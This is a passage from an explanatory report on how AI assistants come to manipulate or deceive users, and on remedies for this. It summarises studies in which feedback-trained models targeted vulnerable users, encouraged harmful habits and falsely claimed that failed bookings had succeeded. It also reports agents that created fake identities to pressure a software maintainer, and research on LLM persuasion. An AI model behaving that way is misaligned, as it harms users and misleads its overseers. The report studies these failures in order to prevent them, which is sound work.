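| Manipulation | Influence that she is to some degree unaware of; definitions disagree on whether it also requires intent or harm |

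On this account, deception is one form of manipulation.

In *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) object to relying too heavily on whether a person is aware of the influence. Their counterexample is the guilt trip. If the assistant writes, "The client will be so disappointed if you say no," the user may see what it is doing and still give in. This isn't coercion in the sense of leaving her a single acceptable option, because she could refuse. It isn't persuasion either, because she hasn't willingly accepted the pressure. They still regard hidden influence as a good rough sign of manipulation.

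Intent is hard to establish for a program. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) describes a test from earlier work that looks only at behaviour: an agent intended an outcome if it would not have minded acting differently had that outcome been certain anyway. If the user were going to say yes to either question, both would be worth 9 to an assistant that earns points for approvals, so it would have no reason to prefer the leading one. By this test, it asked the leading question to get the yes. An assistant that used the same words because they were shorter would still prefer them, so the test would not show that it intended the yes.

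Regulators could also avoid the question of the agent's own intent. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests inferring intent from the aims of the designer, the product or the user, or asking whether the effect was foreseeable, as in negligence law. A designer who rewards an agent for getting approvals can foresee that it will ask leading questions, even if the designer didn't want it to.

### Three hard cases

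Mirsky and colleagues note that selective disclosure can change someone's decision even when every disclosed fact is true. Carroll, Chan and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to keep a friend off a plane and tells him about recent crashes, all of which happened. Similarly, the assistant could tell its user that her colleague is free on Friday without adding that he would have to cancel a day off. A rule against false statements would allow both. The definition of deception covers them if the speaker intends to create a false belief, such as that this flight is unusually dangerous or that Friday suits the colleague. If the assistant left out the day off because it judged the detail unimportant, it didn't deceive her, though she may make the same bad decision.

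The default on an organ donation form strongly affects how many people register, because changing it takes effort. If the assistant fills in Friday as the default because the user has asked for quieter Thursdays, this nudge uses the same inertia for her benefit. It would not be manipulation under definitions that require harm, unless bypassing her deliberation counts as a harm. Appeals to emotion don't always seem manipulative either. A graphic picture on a cigarette packet may give smokers no new information, but many people would see it as a fair warning.

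**A tutor who changes what a pupil wants.** Some researchers have proposed treating all intentional influence as manipulation, which avoids having to decide what counts as harm. Carroll, Chan and colleagues object that a program that puts mathematics exercises in the best order for learning would then count as manipulative, because its whole purpose is to change what pupils believe. A good tutor may also get a pupil to like mathematics, which the pupil did not ask for when she signed up. But she agreed to be taught and can usually see what the tutor is trying to do, whereas the user who got the leading question had not agreed to any such influence.

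### When the person's wishes change

The tutor example is also a problem for the score that worked for the calendar. That score is based on what the person wanted beforehand, so for a pupil who had hated mathematics, every successful lesson would count as a failure.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study this problem with a planning model in which the person's reward can change. At each step t the person has a cognitive state θₜ, covering their preferences, beliefs and emotions, and the agent's actions can affect the next one. Two obvious ways to score the agent are

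by their wishes at each moment: Σₜ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θₜ)

by their wishes at the start: Σₜ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θ₀)

In the paper's example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He rates the first round −100, but it turns him into a believer, and he rates each later round +100. Three rounds total −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, compared with 0 for doing nothing, so a system that scores each round by Bob's wishes at the time will convert him. Recommender systems that add up clicks use roughly this score.

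Scoring the system by Bob's initial wishes prevents the conversion. But if Bob already believed in conspiracy theories when the system learned his wishes, it will keep showing them to him and never help him stop believing them. Carroll, Foote and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". A therapy chatbot scored this way could keep encouraging unhealthy patterns of thought that its user would otherwise have come to question.

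In the calendar example, the choice between the two scores matters if the leading question really changes the user's mind. She then wants the move in the extra 15% of cases, so the leading question scores 8.5 again when judged by her later wishes.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues compare eight ways of scoring an agent when people's wishes can change. All eight either risk unwanted influence or make the agent so cautious that it often does nothing. They also show that the same mathematics can describe a different story in which the influence looks desirable. Bob's numbers, for example, would also fit a pupil who hates her first lesson and loves the later ones, so a designer can't tell from the numbers alone which influence is acceptable.

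The person can supply part of the missing information. Carroll, Chan and colleagues suggest asking people how they would like to be influenced, for example how much time they want to spend on a platform next month, and asking again afterwards whether they approve of the change. A company that profits from that time has a reason not to ask. The user could tell her assistant to push her about exercise but never about meetings. Her later approval is weaker evidence than her earlier permission, since the influence may have produced it.

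### Models that learned to target vulnerable users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether ordinary training can produce such behaviour. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that already had safety training, and repeatedly trained it on conversations that simulated users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The simulated users rewarded the wrong things in four kinds of conversation:

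| The user | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|
| Wants support for a harmful habit, such as drug use | Encourage the habit |
| Asks for a booking, but the booking tool fails | Claim success, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Is unsure whether to try something harmful | Leave out the drawbacks |
| Asks a political question | Agree strongly, however extreme the user's view |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. Williams and colleagues then made the conversations about harmful habits more realistic by having only some users reward the model for encouraging the habit. Even when just 2% did, the model learned to recognise those users from what it knew of their background, and it encouraged their habits while giving everyone else sound advice.

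Simple arithmetic shows why so small a group is enough. Count a thumbs-up as 1 and a thumbs-down as −1, and say that 2% of users reward only encouragement and 98% reward only sound advice:

| What the model does | Average score |
|---|---|
| Encourages everyone | −0.96 |
| Advises everyone well | 0.96 |
| Encourages the 2% and advises the rest well | 1.00 |

The last 0.04 comes entirely from the people the model harms. The harm is hard to see from outside because a tester who isn't in the 2% gets good advice. In line with this, the trained models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for toxicity and for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear.

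The models did not plan in the way this report describes. Training favoured replies that earned good feedback, and no part of the system had to compute how a user would respond. The argument therefore needs only a weaker version of its first premise, because a search carried out during training can produce a policy that steers people. When the researchers had one model write out its reasoning, it nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. They warn that such text may not reflect how the model reached its reply.

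The researchers simulated all the users and designed their feedback to reward bad behaviour, so the study shows what happens if some real users give such feedback, but it doesn't show how many do. The models are also small and two years old. The researchers found the same pattern in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, and they cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback led models to mislead the real people who judged their answers.

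Dunton (2026) reports in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* that agents under test at the UK's AI Security Institute also pressured a real person, creating fake identities to push a software project's maintainer into approving their code.

### How well language models persuade

An agent has more to gain from steering people if it is good at it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. In three of the four experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal before and after discussing it with a persuader for a median of about 14 minutes. The researchers compared the change in their ratings with that of people who had chatted about something unrelated.

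| Human persuaders | Change they produced (percentage points) | Lead of the language models |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had chosen the topics and done about eight hours of paid research. During the coaching, they practised against the model that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments was clearly more persuasive than the models.

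The models seem to have won mainly by saying more. They wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited a model to the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across all groups, this number closely correlated with how far people changed their minds. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and participants could barely tell when a persuader was making things up.

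In the fourth experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking with a model raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, and talking with a professional canvasser raised it by 6.6 pence.

Five to ten months later, the models' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect any effect of the human persuaders. The effect on donations was gone after about four and a half months. The participants were paid volunteers in online studies, talking to strangers about subjects they may not have cared much about.

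The researchers had told the models to persuade, so these experiments don't show whether an agent would try to persuade people unprompted. They do suggest that an agent that searches for persuasive messages will find some, and that false claims may persuade people as well as true ones. A calendar assistant sends one-line questions, so it is closer to the model with the word limit. But it sends them every day, and Hackenburg and colleagues think the effect outside the laboratory may depend on how often people talk to such systems.

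### Which premise each remedy denies

| Remedy | What it changes |
|---|---|
| Remove the response model | The agent no longer predicts how it affects people |
| Ignore gains made through changed preferences | Changing people no longer raises the score |
| Limit the permitted messages, or require honesty | The search leaves out some ways of steering |
| Shorten the horizon | The search leaves out benefits that come later |
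| Penalise loss of human agency | All three premises still hold, but steering pays less |

**Ignoring gains made through changed preferences.** Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, let the agent influence people but give it no credit for doing so. The designer marks part of the world as "delicate", meaning that it is hard to say what it should be like and easy to do harm by deliberately changing it. Political beliefs are one example. The agent then picks the action a that maximises

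E[U(a, Z₀)]

where Z₀ is the delicate part as it would have been if the agent had taken some default action.

In their demonstration, an agent is hurrying to an ice cream before it melts. The long path gives a reward of 1. The short path would give a reward of 10, but a person is standing on it, next to a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. The new agent calculates as though the person will be standing there whatever it does, so pushing gains it nothing and it takes the long path.

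In the calendar example, the delicate part is whether the user wants the move, and the neutral question is the default. The assistant still earns points for approvals, but it must assume that 80% of users will agree whichever question it asks, so both questions score 7. This removes the reward for leading her but adds no penalty. If the leading question is slightly shorter, the assistant may use it anyway, and she still ends up with the unwanted moves. The remedy also fails if the leading question works by making it awkward to refuse, without changing what she wants. The leading question then still scores 8.5, because the gain doesn't depend on the part the designer marked as delicate.

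Farquhar and colleagues found a similar limit in a simulated recommender system. With the new objective, users' tastes drifted less and the recommendations stayed about as accurate. Some drift remained because the simulated users grew more interested in whatever they saw, so even random recommendations changed their tastes somewhat. The method is safe only if the delicate part is stable, meaning that unintended influence does little harm. Proving stability is an open problem, and so is estimating, outside a simulation, what would have happened under the default action.

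It also discards good influence along with bad. If a pupil's interest in mathematics counts as delicate, the tutor gains nothing by awakening it.

**Limiting the permitted messages.** If the assistant can ask only the neutral question, it can't choose the leading one. The experiment with the word limit suggests that even a crude restriction can make a difference, though the restricted model was still as persuasive as a coached debater. The assistant could still choose when to ask. If it earns points for approvals and the user agrees to anything when she is rushing to a meeting, it will ask her then. A fixed list of messages also rules out useful ones that the designer didn't foresee, which are much of the reason for using a language model.

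A ban on false statements would stop the assistant from inventing a client's deadline but not from telling selective truths, and it can push a system toward subtler methods. Williams and colleagues had a second language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task, the trained model stopped lying about failed bookings and instead learned to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to travel in such weather. Adding safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, improved the models' scores on safety tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour.

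A stricter rule would forbid any message by which the agent intends to create a false belief. That would cover the colleague's day off, but someone would have to detect the intention. The rule would also allow the leading question if Friday works better for everyone.

**Shortening the horizon.** An agent that looks only one step ahead would not try to influence Bob, because the first conspiracy theory scores −100 and the gains come later. A recommender can't get someone addicted in a single step either. But the leading question is rewarded immediately, and the models Williams and colleagues studied learned to manipulate in conversations of only one or two turns. Training over up to ten steps did not clearly make the behaviour worse, which the researchers attributed to unstable training. Carroll, Foote and colleagues add that a shorter horizon can create new incentives to influence people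 while removing others.

For an agent that works with people, training that counts only the next reply has a serious drawback. As the previous section described, it discourages useful questions.

Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) argue in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* that doing what people intend is not a safe enough goal, because a capable system can change what they intend. After a year of good suggestions, the calendar user might approve everything and rarely think of an alternative. An assistant that measured only whether she got what she wanted would count this as a complete success. They propose a separate objective that protects people's long-term capacity to make choices and act on them, and penalises its loss even when the person is satisfied.

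In their simple simulations, people lost options even when the systems were truthful and never coerced them, because small biases in the recommendations grew. They suggest a fixed limit on how much a system may influence a person's values as one remedy. The rest of the proposal is mainly conceptual, and they acknowledge that modelling the future agency of many people would take a lot of computation. They also argue that AI systems must increasingly judge whether people are losing agency. An assistant would then have to judge, and could misjudge, whether a user who happily lets it manage her diary has chosen this freely or lost the habit of choosing.

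Mirsky and colleagues more modestly suggest measuring whether people delegate, check and step in when they should, rather than whether they approve. An assistant evaluated this way would gain nothing from getting a user to agree to something they should have questioned.

### An agent that does not model its influence

The simplest remedy would be to remove the agent's model of how people respond. Carroll, Chan and colleagues describe a version in which the designer has the agent plan as if its messages had no effect on certain parts of a person's state. The agent then can't plan to exploit an effect that its model leaves out.

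But an agent can influence people without modeling them, as the random recommender did when it changed people's tastes. A language model can also pick up manipulative phrasing from the novels and web pages it learned from, and training on feedback can reinforce that phrasing if it works. An assistant that doesn't model how its questions affect people might well write "Friday works better for everyone, so shall I move the review?" because it sounds helpful.

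An agent that couldn't predict people's responses would also be less able to treat them carefully. An assistant can see that the wording of the leading question is the problem only if it predicts that 95% of users will say yes when only 80% wanted the move. With the same model, it can notice that a user is too rushed to read a request, or that a true statement will mislead her. Whether it uses those predictions to protect her judgement or to get around it depends on how it is scored and on the limits its designers set.
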